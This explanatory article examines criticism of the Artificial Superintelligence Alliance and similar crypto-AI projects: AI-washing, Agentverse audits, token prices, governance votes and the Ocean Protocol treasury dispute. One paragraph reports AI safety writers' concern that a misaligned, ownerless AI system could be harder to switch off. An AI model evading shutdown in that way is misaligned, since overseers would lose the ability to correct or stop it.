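# Criticism of crypto-AI projects such as the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

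## What is the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, and what do critics object to?

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance is a group of cryptocurrency projects that want to build advanced artificial intelligence that no single company controls. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed it in March 2024, when they agreed to merge their crypto tokens into one. They say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and then superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. The Alliance is one of a number of "crypto-AI" projects, which issue a tradable token and use it to pay for AI services, data or computing power. Other well-known examples are Bittensor, Render and Numerai. Academics, lawyers and AI safety writers have all criticised the Alliance or projects like it, and Ocean Protocol has since left.

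### Paying for an AI service with a token

A blockchain is a transaction record that many computers keep, so that no single party can rewrite it. A token is a tradable unit on that record. People use tokens to pay for services, vote on a project's affairs, or bet on the price. One token often allows all three, so its buyers may buy it for different reasons.

Suppose a small company wants an AI model to sort its photographs, and finds one that a developer has listed on SingularityNET's marketplace. According to *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024), SingularityNET stores a description of each service, its price, information identifying the organisation behind it, and an endpoint, which is the network address that receives requests. The developer sets the price per request in AGIX, SingularityNET's token. To buy, the company puts AGIX into escrow in a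 smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases the tokens to the developer only on delivery. The sorting happens off the blockchain, on the provider's own servers, according to the survey of such markets in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

The escrow and payment happen on-chain, meaning the blockchain carries them out and records them. The model runs off-chain, on ordinary computers, much as it would if the company had paid by credit card. The blockchain lets the buyer find and pay a seller without a marketplace owner who takes a cut and sets the terms.

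Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024), a law firm's briefing on the merger, describes a common arrangement in which a for-profit company develops a protocol (the rules and software of a network), while a non-profit foundation receives a large share of the tokens and manages their distribution. Major changes need a majority vote of all token holders or of a narrower group. Voters usually have one vote per token, so a large holder outweighs many small ones. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, members' votes and code on a blockchain are supposed to run the whole organization, with no board or chief executive.

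A DAO makes decisions by vote, but someone still has to hold its keys. It often keeps its funds in a multisig wallet, a crypto account that releases money only when a set number of keyholders sign. Keys also control much else in these systems, and a thief who obtains them can act without a vote. In September 2026 an attacker used keys from the Alliance's own ecosystem to drain the Fetch.ai bridge, software that moves tokens from one blockchain to another. The attacker took hundreds of millions of tokens from Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and a smaller project, NuNet, and made about $2.25 million, according to *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026).

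### The three founding projects

Fetch.ai builds software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and deal with one another. For example, a person's agent is meant to find a hotel's agent and book a room. Agents register in an on-chain directory called the Almanac so that others can find them, and they pay each other through a blockchain. A 2024 addendum to the ASI Alliance's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Vision Paper* lists hotel bookings, shopping and trades as the intended uses. Fetch.ai's founder, Humayun Sheikh, was an early investor in the AI laboratory DeepMind.

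SingularityNET runs a research programme as well as the marketplace in the photograph example. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, holds a doctorate in mathematics and has worked on AGI for much of his career. His main project is OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source system that takes a "neural-symbolic" approach, combining neural networks, the technology underneath today's chatbots, with explicit logical reasoning over a graph of linked concepts. The largest AI companies have instead bet on large language models. In the joint press release carried by ITWeb Africa as *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), Goertzel said the Alliance's goals included a decentralized system of this kind that would outdo the rest of the world in areas such as scientific reasoning and artistic creativity.

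Ocean Protocol, which Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon co-founded, is a data exchange. *Decentralized Technologies for AI Hubs* (2023) describes the two kinds of token it uses. A non-fungible token, which is unique, represents ownership of a dataset or other intellectual property. Fungible tokens, which are interchangeable, let their holders use the data under a given licence. The data's owner can limit this access to one person or to a period of time.

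The commercial case for the merger was that the three projects together could in principle supply data, models and agents to the same customer. Pon described the common token as "the glue" that would give everybody the same incentives.

### What merged and what did not

Fetch.ai published the plan on 27 March 2024 in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). Fetch.ai would rename its own token, FET, as ASI and create about 1.48 billion more, and holders of the other two tokens could exchange theirs at fixed rates. The table shows how the planned supply of 2.63 billion tokens would be divided. The FET row and the percentages are calculated from the announced figures.

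| Token | Project | New tokens per old token | Share of merged supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FET | Fetch.ai | 1 | about 1.15 billion (44%) |
| AGIX | SingularityNET | 0.433350 | 867 million (33%) |
| OCEAN | Ocean Protocol | 0.433226 | 611 million (23%) |

The announcement put the combined value at $7.5 billion. This is a "fully diluted" value, the market price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist, including those not yet in circulation. It does not mean that investors had put in $7.5 billion or that the Alliance had that sum to spend on research. It equals roughly $2.85 per token, and FET has since fallen far below that.

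Token holders of Fetch.ai and SingularityNET voted for the merger, and Fetch.ai announced the result on 16 April in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024). Ocean Protocol joined without a vote by its token holders. The token exchange began on 1 July.

The token's new name, ASI, was never fully adopted. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, nobody created a new smart contract for an ASI token. FET took on the new name, but most exchanges kept listing it as FET. The second phase of the merger plan was to introduce the actual ASI token along with a network upgrade, but in 2025 the ASI Alliance still gave its date as "TBD". On its website, the Alliance now mostly calls the token FET too.

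The old tokens did not disappear either. Conversion was voluntary, and Fetch.ai had promised that there would be no deadline, although Mayer Brown had expected a mandatory conversion that would leave AGIX and OCEAN defunct. By the time Ocean left in October 2025, holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN. About 37,000 addresses still held the remaining 270 million, which continued to trade on major exchanges.

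The three foundations stayed separate, and each kept its own legal identity, leaders, staff and treasury. Fetch.ai wrote in its announcement, "Each Foundation is still free to do as they like." The founders proposed a new foundation in Singapore to sit above them, with a four-man council of Sheikh (chairman), Goertzel (chief executive), McConaghy and Pon. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the closest parallel in ordinary business was a joint venture. They noted that the deal guaranteed a common token but not that the three projects would ever build anything together.

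### The aim, and who belongs today

In its vision paper, headed *Building Decentralized Artificial Superintelligence*, the Alliance calls itself an open-source foundation for AI research, claims to be larger than any other independent one, and says that its aim is to build a superintelligence that is decentralized. The paper defines superintelligence as AI "smarter than the smartest human," a lower bar than some writers set.

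The ASI Alliance uses "decentralized" in a political sense as well as a technical one. Its *Key Benefits of the Partnership* presents the alliance mainly as an alternative to Big Tech's control over how AI is developed, used and monetized. In the joint press release, Goertzel said that no party with "their own biased interests" should own or control AGI. Much of the criticism comes from people who share this worry about concentrated power but don't think a merger of tokens does much about it.

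The membership has changed since the launch. CUDOS, a cloud computing provider founded by Matt Hawkins, joined in autumn 2024 after a proposal on 11 September and a community vote later that month. According to The Defiant's *AI-Focused ASI Alliance Aims To Onboard Cudos As Fourth Member*, the terms gave holders one FET for roughly 118.3 CUDOS after a 5% fee and raised the total supply of FET to about 2.72 billion. CUDOS holders had a three-month vesting period. The Alliance also planned to absorb Paal AI, which makes chatbots for Telegram and Discord, but Paal does not appear among its members.

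Ocean has left, and as of 2026 the members are Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS. The ASI Alliance's *Team* page lists Goertzel as chief executive and Sheikh as chairman. It also names Hawkins and claims more than 300 experts across the three organisations. Datawallet's June 2026 guide, *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*, describes their products as an agent platform called ASI:One, a family of language models called ASI-1, a computing service called ASI:Cloud, and a blockchain called ASI:Chain.

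### Three charges

Researchers in finance and computer science accuse crypto-AI projects of hype, saying that they sell tokens by promoting AI that does not exist yet or has little to do with the token. Overstating how much AI a product contains, or how well it works, to attract money is usually called AI-washing. The finance researcher Mafrur examined what the tokens do in practice and called most of these projects an "illusion of decentralized AI," in which the tokens serve mainly for speculation and most of the computing happens off-chain. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a computer science paper, makes the same criticism and supports it with an industry analysis. The paper does not reject combining AI and blockchains, since it explores how AI agents and blockchains might come to trust each other. Academics get credit for striking findings, but they do not obviously gain if the price of FET falls.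 The Alliance's leaders have a more direct interest in how the projects are judged, since their foundations hold tokens and any news of progress towards AGI may move the price.

Critics of the projects' governance say that token holders do not really run them, despite what the projects tell holders. The ASI Alliance has stated on its website that "all decisions flow through FET voting," while each member keeps its own procedures. Lawyers at Mayer Brown read the founding documents and found that holders would vote on certain prescribed matters, while the council and the foundations would decide many others. They added that these bodies have no fiduciary duty to token holders, meaning no legal obligation to put the holders' interests first. Mayer Brown has a digital assets practice, and its briefing is more a caution to possible clients than an attack. The firm also acknowledges that the Alliance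 might benefit its holders. Ocean Protocol is a much less impartial critic, because it left the Alliance amid governance disputes that have gone to litigation and has its own token to support.

Writers on AI safety make a different objection, which applies however good the Alliance's technology and elections are. They doubt that decentralizing control helps with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A misaligned system is dangerous whoever owns it, and one that nobody owns may be harder to switch off. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, argues instead that an open and decentralized approach is the best way to avoid disaster. The safety writers have no token to sell, but they are not neutral either. Some of them want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and would oppose such a project under any form of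 ownership.

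## How much AI is there behind the tokens?

Critics who accuse these projects of AI-washing mostly argue that the blockchain adds little to the AI, and that the price of the tokens depends on excitement about products that are ordinary or unfinished. They can't simply claim that there is no AI, because the company in the earlier example, which paid a SingularityNET developer to sort its photographs, gets a working AI model for its tokens.

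### What happens on the blockchain

*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compared ten tokens, including FET, AGIX and OCEAN, and found that most of the projects use the blockchain much as the photograph service does, to list and pay for AI that runs elsewhere. In that service, the photographs and the results travel over the ordinary internet. SingularityNET can also bundle payments for many requests into a single settlement on the blockchain, because public blockchains handle far fewer transactions per second than a busy AI service needs.

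The escrow protects the company if the developer takes the money and disappears, but not if the developer does the work badly. The developer could advertise a large, accurate model and quietly run a cheaper one. The company might notice mislabelled photographs, but it couldn't tell which model had labelled them. To find out, it would have to run the advertised model itself on the same photographs, and then it would hardly need the developer. Mafrur calls this the "verification dilemma."

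One partial remedy is to have several providers do the same job and pay them only if their answers agree, but then the buyer pays several times over. Another is for the provider to attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output, though at the time of Mafrur's review this worked only for small models. A third is secure hardware that certifies the computation, which requires the buyer to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

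Customers of OpenAI or Google can't check the computation either, but those companies don't claim that customers needn't trust them, and they usually offer service agreements. Crypto-AI projects promise to reduce the need for trust, and Mafrur found that they do so for payments but not for the AI. Of the ten projects, only Cortex runs its models on the blockchain itself, and few people have adopted it.

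Mafrur also doubts that tokens make these services better. He concluded that many projects copy a conventional AI service and add token payments and voting. Much of what SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol offer resembles what people can get from ordinary web services or public repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, but buyers must first set up a crypto wallet and acquire the right token.

He sees more promise in a few designs. Numerai, a hedge fund, gets its predictions from data scientists around the world, who stake its token on their own models and lose some of it if the models do badly. The token serves a purpose there that a credit card payment would not. Ocean's "compute-to-data" method lets a model train on a dataset without the owner handing the data over, which could allow training on medical records that hospitals would never upload to a marketplace.

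Mafrur worked from project documents and earlier research. He describes usage as modest but gives no figures, so his paper is better evidence of how these systems work than of how much they are used. Its subtitle, *The Illusion of Decentralized AI?*, is more critical than its conclusion, which leaves that question open.

### Testing Agentverse

Agentverse, the platform where developers host and list Fetch.ai agents, is easier to check from outside, since anyone with an account can send it requests and see the responses. Dey and Viradecha (2026) tested it in early 2026 for *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*. Fetch.ai's documentation listed about 204 endpoints, each of which lets another program make one kind of request, such as starting an agent or fetching its logs. They found that 29 worked fully with a standard access key and another 15 needed further authentication or extra parameters.

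Dey and Viradecha tested categories of endpoints and did not give a result for every endpoint, so the other 160 are not necessarily broken. They report that Fetch.ai had retired one old version of the interface, and that most of the newer endpoints for managing individual hosted agents returned "not found" errors. Part of the shortfall is therefore out-of-date documentation, and part is functions that Fetch.ai described before making them available.

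They also listed 62 missing capabilities. A hosted agent can store pairs of names and values but can't search its own memory. Developers can't see earlier versions of their code or test changes before deploying them. Each agent runs as a single copy, so a popular one can't expand to meet demand. Fetch.ai publishes no uptime guarantee.

The number 62 sounds worse than it is, because Dey and Viradecha compared Agentverse with cloud services such as Amazon's, which have had twenty years to grow, and with their own design for an ideal agent platform in 2030. Their list includes insurance for agents and loans against an agent's future earnings. They rate Agentverse among the most mature platforms of its kind, and the eight operations they timed took about a fifth of a second on average. But they also call it "a capable prototype rather than a production-grade infrastructure platform," and the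 audit as a whole roughly supports that description.

Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) give a more flattering account in *Fetch.ai*, calling the company's technology "industrial-strength." Three of the five authors work for Fetch.ai, and the other two are at Oxford, including Michael Wooldridge, a leading researcher on systems of interacting agents. Wooldridge and colleagues write that each agent on Agentverse runs in an isolated environment, which reduces the risk of leaking passwords and keys. But Dey and Viradecha list isolation between agents as missing, and found that all the agents in one account share the same stored secrets.

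Both could be partly right if Fetch.ai separates customers from one another but not the agents within an account. In that case, one compromised agent could still expose the keys of a developer's other agents.

Neither paper provides much evidence about how intelligent the agents are. The audit tests the platform they run on, which can work well even if the agents are very simple programs.

### Thirty-six thousand agents or 2.7 million

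Fetch.ai advertises Agentverse as an open directory of 2.7 million agents. Dey and Viradecha give a figure of 36,338, from a survey of several agent platforms in March 2026. The advertised figure is about 74 times as large.

The smaller figure comes from directly querying the Almanac, Fetch.ai's register of agents. According to Wooldridge and colleagues, each registration in the Almanac's blockchain contract requires a fee and expires unless the agent renews it. A count of the Almanac may therefore leave out abandoned agents.

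It is less clear what the 2.7 million covers. Dey and Viradecha attribute an earlier Fetch.ai figure of more than 2 million to the "broader ecosystem." According to Agentverse's *Agent Discovery & Growth Platform* page, developers can register agents that run elsewhere as well as those it hosts. The 2.7 million might include those external agents, every agent ever created, or both. Without a definition from Fetch.ai, the figure can't be called false, but it isn't much use as a measure of activity.

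Even the smaller number may include agents that nobody uses or that contain no AI. In Fetch.ai's framework, an agent is a program whose functions run in response to events such as a message arriving or a timer going off. A developer can put a language model inside it, but a few lines of code that check the weather every hour would also qualify. Computer scientists used "agent" for such programs for decades before ChatGPT, but a buyer of FET in 2026 could easily read "2.7 million agents" as 2.7 million AI assistants.

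### The model, the research and the new blockchain

Wooldridge and colleagues in effect reply to Mafrur. They use the blockchain to let strangers' agents find each other, prove their identities and make payments, and don't try to put AI models on it.

In their main example, a user in Cambridge tells ASI:One, Fetch.ai's language model, that they want to send a fragile parcel to London by 5 p.m. ASI:One finds one agent for a packaging company and another for deliveries. The delivery agent requests bids from couriers' agents and rejects any whose digital signature doesn't match the sender. The user approves the winning price of 25 FET, which stays in escrow until the parcel arrives.

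This is a sensible use of a blockchain, and it does more than add payments to an ordinary chatbot. But a valid signature proves only who made a bid. To judge whether a courier will be careful with the parcel, the design relies on another agent, which reads the couriers' reviews online and uses a language model to score them. The buyer must therefore still trust an AI judgement made off-chain. The example is also a sketch, with placeholder code where the agent would collect the reviews, so it is evidence of a design and not of a delivery business.

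ASI:One is a real product. According to VentureBeat, Fetch.ai launched it in beta with a broader release planned for early 2026, and Dey and Viradecha found its interface available to developers that spring. Wooldridge and colleagues call the model "proprietary" and "closed-source," which seems inconsistent with the Alliance's description of itself as an open-source foundation. They say it can plan, use tools and query the Almanac. Judging whether it does these things as well as current leading models would require scores on the same tests, preferably from someone outside the company.

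SingularityNET bases its claim to be doing AGI research mainly on Hyperon, a framework in which researchers might one day build AGI. It released an alpha, or early test version, in 2024, along with a programming language called MeTTa. Outside researchers can inspect the code, which is better evidence against the charge of fake AI than any advertisement. But the framework is still far from AGI, and FET holders get no share in it.

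ASI:Chain, the Alliance's planned blockchain for AI, was also unfinished when Dey and Viradecha wrote. In the second quarter of 2026 it had reached the testnet stage, in which a blockchain is tried out on a separate network. The Alliance aimed to launch the full network in late 2026 or early 2027.

### What moved the price

Token prices should respond to what the projects release if buyers are mainly judging these products. The best-known evidence that prices respond to something else comes from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Ante and Demir (2024), in *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies*, studied ten AI tokens, including FET and AGIX, over the following two weeks. None of the tokens gave its holders a stake in OpenAI.

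Ante and Demir used 100 days of earlier prices to estimate how each token normally moved with Bitcoin, and then calculated

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × Bitcoin's return)

where α is the token's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to Bitcoin. The average β was only about 0.04, so Bitcoin explained almost none of the tokens' movements. Over the two weeks the abnormal returns added up to 41.68%. This is an average across the ten tokens, so some gained a good deal more. According to CoinGecko, FET rose 50% and AGIX 20% while Bitcoin gained 1%.

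The timing of the gain is more informative than its total. The average abnormal return was 2.71% on the day ChatGPT launched. More than half of the two-week gain came on day nine, when the average abnormal return was 22.59% and Google searches for ChatGPT were reaching a temporary peak. ChatGPT was famous by then, but it had hardly had time to change what Fetch.ai or SingularityNET had built.

Ante and Demir see this as reasonable. In their view, ChatGPT signaled the quality of AI in general, so investors raised their estimate of anything connected with it. That could be true of some buyers. But in *Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT*, Ballis and Anastasiou (2023) found that when prices fell between November 2022 and February 2023, investors in these tokens tended to copy each other regardless of their own beliefs.

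The 41% figure is also less precise than it looks, with a standard error of 13.5 percentage points. The ten tokens tended to rise and fall together, so they provide less evidence than ten independent cases would. Still, the direction is hard to doubt, since nine of the ten had positive abnormal returns. This is good evidence that a fashion for AI can lift the whole group, but not that any particular project lied about its technology.

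FET later rose much further, peaking at just under $3.50 in late March 2024, around the time of the merger announcement. By September 2026 it had fallen roughly 94%, to about 21 cents, based on The Block's valuation of 59 million FET at $12.37 million. Weakness across crypto can't account for the first part of that fall, because Bitcoin was worth about 50% more in the summer of 2025 than at FET's peak. Render and Bittensor's TAO were also well below their 2024 highs by then, so the problem wasn't confined to the Alliance. Its members dispute who is to blame for part of FET's decline.

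The holding that The Block valued once belonged to Interactive Strength, an unusual buyer of FET that makes exercise equipment, including a vertical climbing machine. Derrick reports in *Interactive Strength to build $500m FET treasury, partners with Fetch.ai* that the company announced a plan in June 2025 to buy up to $500 million of FET as a reserve, beginning with about $55 million from the investment firms ATW Partners and DWF Labs. The plan in effect offered stock market investors a way to bet on the token.

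Interactive Strength's bet on FET lasted about six months. The company disclosed in its 2025 accounts that it had spent $25 million on 34 million FET, about 73 cents each, and received another 33 million. The tokens secured its debts, and their value had to stay above 150% of an agreed amount. When the price fell too far in October, ATW demanded more security and then sold tokens until it had raised about $18.9 million. In December DWF took the tokens that secured its own loan.

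By the end of the year Interactive Strength had no FET left. It had put its 67 million tokens towards its debts at an average of 29 cents each, and it recorded a loss of $27.7 million on them. Interactive Strength's *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026) also shows no digital assets at the end of March, so The Block's tracker, which still listed the company as holding 59 million FET in September, appears to be out of date.

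None of this demand had much to do with using AI agents. A company that wants agents to book its deliveries needs only a little FET at a time, whereas Interactive Strength was buying tens of millions to hold. When its lenders sold, the agents on Agentverse were no worse than the day before. The price of FET is therefore a poor measure of the technology, whether critics cite its fall as proof that the AI is fake or promoters cite its rise as proof that it is real.

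### Goertzel and the charge of hype

Critics have accused Goertzel of hype since before the Alliance existed. In 2017 he was chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, which made Sophia, a humanoid robot that gave interviews and received Saudi citizenship. He was also preparing SingularityNET's first token sale, held that December, and Sophia helped promote the project. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, compared Sophia to a conjuring trick.

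Goertzel did not claim that the robot was an AGI. He told The Verge in November 2017 that it was not ideal for people to think so, but that believing AGI had already arrived was a smaller mistake than believing it never would. He expected AGI in five to ten years. His answer was candid, but worrying from somebody about to sell tokens, because it treated the public's overestimate as fairly harmless. That may be true for the field of AI, but it is less true for someone who buys a token because of that overestimate.

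Goertzel's predicted dates have also moved. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try." His 2017 forecast was for some time between 2022 and 2027, and in 2024 he thought human-level AGI plausible between 2027 and 2032. The 2006 prediction was conditional, and he could fairly say that the condition was never met. Rapid progress since 2022 has made his recent dates sound much less eccentric than they once did. But most of that progress has come from large language models at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so AGI could arrive on his schedule without any contribution from Hyperon or FET.

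## Do token holders govern these projects?

When the merger passed in April 2024, Goertzel said in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* that the partners would develop superintelligence "in an open, democratic, and decentralized manner." FET holders can vote on some matters, but the founding plan also required the founders to agree. A year later, the people who held the keys to Ocean Protocol's community treasury converted 661 million tokens, and Ocean's former partners are still asking which vote authorized the conversion.

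### The founders' council

According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, three kinds of decision had to go to token holders as of April 2024: admitting a new project, creating more tokens, and changing the constitution of the Alliance's council. Each needed approval from two-thirds of the council and a majority of the token holders' votes. The council could also put other important matters to a vote. Even after a vote, a decision was not binding until each of the three foundations had ratified it.

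The council had four proposed members, so a two-thirds majority required three votes, and any two members could block a proposal. Two of the four were Ocean's co-founders, Pon and McConaghy. Token holders could reject the council's proposals in these three areas, but they had not chosen the council, because the founders had proposed themselves.

Mayer Brown also found that the Alliance had not explained how each foundation would identify its own voters once their tokens merged. Before the merger, SingularityNET could consult holders of its token, AGIX. Afterward, everyone held the same token, so it was unclear whose votes would count as SingularityNET's.

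The lawyers warned more generally that the few people who hold a DAO's keys often control it in practice, and often have no legal duty to follow its votes. This warning turned out to matter most. Token holders are also unlikely to have a joint venture partner's usual right to inspect the records, even when a foundation backs the DAO.

### The merger votes

The three projects each approved the merger in a different way. Fetch.ai held three votes, open only to holders who had staked their FET (locked it up to help secure the blockchain). The blockchain tracker Valopers lists the results in *ASI-01* (2024), *ASI-02* (2024) and *ASI-03* (2024).

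| Vote | Turnout | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch.ai: turn FET into ASI | 44.81% | 99.81% |
| Fetch.ai: merge AGIX | 43.79% | 99.55% |
| Fetch.ai: merge OCEAN | 43.74% | 99.75% |
| SingularityNET: join the merger | not given in the announcement | passed, with a supermajority required |
| Ocean Protocol | no vote | no vote |

The turnout figures appear to cover staked tokens only. Holders cast about 247.5 million FET in the first vote. If that was 44.81% of eligible tokens, about 552 million were eligible. Fetch.ai's total supply was about 1.15 billion FET, so the votes cast represented roughly 21% of it.

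Majorities above 99% may well reflect real enthusiasm, though holders who disliked the plan could also sell their tokens. Each vote needed 40% turnout to count, so opponents would have done better by abstaining than by voting no. The vote on OCEAN would have failed if about 21 million fewer FET had been voted. Holders voted fewer than 600,000 FET against it.

SingularityNET gave each AGIX token one vote, whether its owner held it on the Ethereum or Cardano blockchain, according to the ASI Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?*

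FET holders voted on whether to admit Ocean, but OCEAN holders had no vote on whether to join. A post on Binance, the crypto exchange, attributed this to Ocean having already given up control over the creation of OCEAN tokens. Ocean could not cancel or alter anyone's OCEAN, and since conversion turned out to be voluntary, each holder could decide alone whether to swap. But this is only a partial answer, because joining also tied the project to new partners and a new council.

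### Who usually wins a token vote

Researchers who study DAOs mostly find that a few large holders make the decisions. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) cites five earlier studies that found voting power highly concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research in which voters who each had more than 5% of the vote on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Voting power is concentrated partly because projects allocate large shares of their tokens to the treasury, contributors and investors. Exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase also hold large amounts of governance tokens, which they have never voted with but technically could.

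Voting rules can concentrate voting power further. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined 48 large DAOs on Ethereum and found that three common mechanisms add to the concentration: registering tokens before a vote, staking them, and delegating votes to someone else. Projects introduced these mechanisms to improve security or participation. Fetch.ai's staking rule, for example, left more than half of all FET without a vote.

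Delegation could help small holders by letting them lend their votes to someone with time to read the proposals. But *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) describes research on the crypto exchange Uniswap in which a disproportionate share of delegated votes went to delegates with ties to major venture capital firms, and to others who owned few tokens themselves. None of this work measures who holds FET, but it does show that letting token holders vote isn't enough to establish that a project's community is in charge.

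When turnout is low, a holder with much less than half the supply can decide a vote alone. In a hypothetical case, one owner has 286 million FET out of a supply of 2.63 billion, or about 11%, and every token can vote. At 20% turnout, holders cast 526 million votes, and the owner's 286 million outnumber the other 240 million. The owner keeps a majority until turnout reaches about 22%, which is twice the owner's share. At 30% turnout, the owner needs only about 22% of the other votes to win.

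In July 2025 a company linked to Ocean acquired 286 million FET. That would have been enough to decide any of Fetch.ai's votes in 2024, each of which drew fewer than 250 million FET. The company's critics accuse it of selling the tokens, not of voting with them.

### OceanDAO and its treasury

OceanDAO did once hold regular votes. Tim Daub, who ran a project that rated datasets, describes them in *The Red Whale that Killed the Ocean DAO* (2023). Each month from late 2020, Ocean Protocol set aside a pool of money, projects posted proposals on a forum, and OCEAN holders voted on which ones got funded. Daub's project won every round it entered. But as the pool grew, anonymous newcomers made outrageous promises to attract votes.

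The disputed tokens were created later. *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, an open letter from the ASI Alliance, traces their history. The Alliance wrote it as Ocean's opponent but relied largely on Ocean's own publications. In May 2023 Ocean announced that it had created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, in a multisig wallet "for community incentives." It then gave up ownership of the token contract. The Alliance's April 2024 vision paper also described around 700 million OCEAN as designed for community incentives and said that the rewards would continue after the merger.

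Ocean says that OceanDAO set up a Cayman Islands company, Ocean Expeditions, in June 2025 and transferred its assets to it. Pon is the company's only director and one of several people who hold keys to its wallet. On 1 July the company converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET.

Bubblemaps (2025), a blockchain analysis firm, traced the FET from there. Unchained reported that the tokens moved through several wallets, and that by 14 October nearly 270 million had gone to Binance or to an over-the-counter provider, a firm that arranges large trades privately.

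Ocean left the Alliance on 9 October, during these transfers, and immediately withdrew its directors. According to The Block, it said it wanted independent funding and its own token economics. It planned to use part of the profits from its spin-out companies to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens to reduce the supply. The Alliance responded mildly at first, saying publicly that "transitions are natural."

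That did not last. On 15 October, Sheikh gave his opinion that if a stand-alone project had done this, people would call it a "rug pull," the term for founders who cash in and abandon their buyers. On 21 October he offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify OceanDAO's keyholders and their connections to the Ocean foundation. Fetch.ai had shared a token with Ocean for more than a year, yet Sheikh, its chief executive, still did not know who controlled the largest block of OCEAN.

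The news outlet Cointelegraph reported on 24 October that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute. Three days later Ocean argued in a post that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, and Fetch.ai went to court the following week.

### Four sums for one set of tokens

Press reports and the two sides put very different values on the tokens. They are measuring different things, as the implied prices show.

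| Sum | What it measures | Implied price per FET |
|---|---|---|
| $191 million | All 286 million FET received in the conversion | 67 cents |
| $120 million | Nearly 270 million FET sent to Binance or the over-the-counter provider | 44 cents |
| Over $100 million | What the plaintiffs say the defendants gained, mainly from selling 263 million FET | at least 38 cents |
| $22.4 million | What Ocean says Ocean Expeditions raised | about 9 cents, if it covers 263 million FET |

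The first three figures are roughly consistent, because the price of FET was falling, but the last doesn't fit. On 21 October a wallet linked to Ocean sent 16.05 million FET, worth $4.19 million, to Binance. That is about 26 cents each, and even at that price 263 million FET would have been worth nearly $69 million.

If Ocean's figure is right, Ocean Expeditions either sold far fewer tokens than the plaintiffs claim or sold them at a very large discount. The blockchain record shows tokens arriving at an exchange or a dealer, but not whether anyone then sold them or for how much. Bank and trading records would show that, and a court could order the defendants to produce them.

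### Whose tokens were they?

Ocean's main defence is that the tokens never belonged to the Alliance. *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025) reports the foundation's claim that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement. On this view, Ocean Expeditions could convert its OCEAN to FET at the published rate and use the FET as it liked, as any other holder could. The foundation says Ocean Expeditions keeps the treasury solely for the community's benefit, and it calls Sheikh's accusations "false, misleading, and libelous."

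Ocean, in turn, says that Fetch.ai still owes 110.9 million FET to the bridge, the contract through which OCEAN holders convert their tokens to FET. It also accuses its partners of minting and selling tokens themselves. Hayes, in *Beyond the Token Merger*, reports that Ocean described the Alliance's governance as "administratively heavy, slow, and prioritizing show over practical product development." In Ocean's account, Fetch.ai pressed it to convert the whole treasury to FET, and it refused because the treasury belonged to an independent third party. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute Ocean's account.

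In an open letter, the Alliance asked Ocean for evidence of its claimed independence. It asked who chose the keyholders, when they come up for re-election, and what OceanDAO has voted on since the grants ended. Above all, it asked which community vote authorized the conversion and the sales that followed. The Alliance proposed a review by neutral contributors, after which token holders would decide what to do with any remaining money.

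These are fair questions, and Ocean's legal argument leaves them unanswered, because OceanDAO could be entirely separate from the foundation and still owe its own community an explanation. The separation is also harder to accept because Pon co-founded Ocean Protocol, sat on the Alliance's council and is now the sole director of the company that holds the tokens.

The Alliance is in a weak position to demand a vote. Its founders accepted Ocean in 2024 without one. When Ocean left, the board suspended the bridge on its own authority, although Fetch.ai had promised holders that they could convert their tokens without a deadline. The board announced the suspension in *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*.

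The suspension affected OCEAN holders who had done nothing to cause it. Converting the remaining 270 million OCEAN at the fixed rate would take about 117 million FET. The board held back about 110 million FET meant for the bridge and asked its lawyers whether the "ASI Community" could decide what to do with them, including burning (destroying) them. FET holders would then vote on tokens set aside for OCEAN holders, who had no vote on joining the Alliance either. Those who kept their OCEAN now own a token that Ocean Protocol itself says is not a governance token and has no intended utility.

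The 81% conversion rate for OCEAN overstates how broadly holders supported the merger, because more than half of the converted tokens came from the community treasury in July 2025. Outside the treasury, holders converted roughly 64% of their OCEAN.

### The lawsuit

Fetch.ai's company Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York on 4 November 2025. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* summarises the complaint. The defendants are Pon, McConaghy, Christina Pon (another co-founder), the Ocean Protocol Foundation, Ocean Expeditions and OceanDAO. The plaintiffs allege fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract, among other things, and want damages and the return of the profits.

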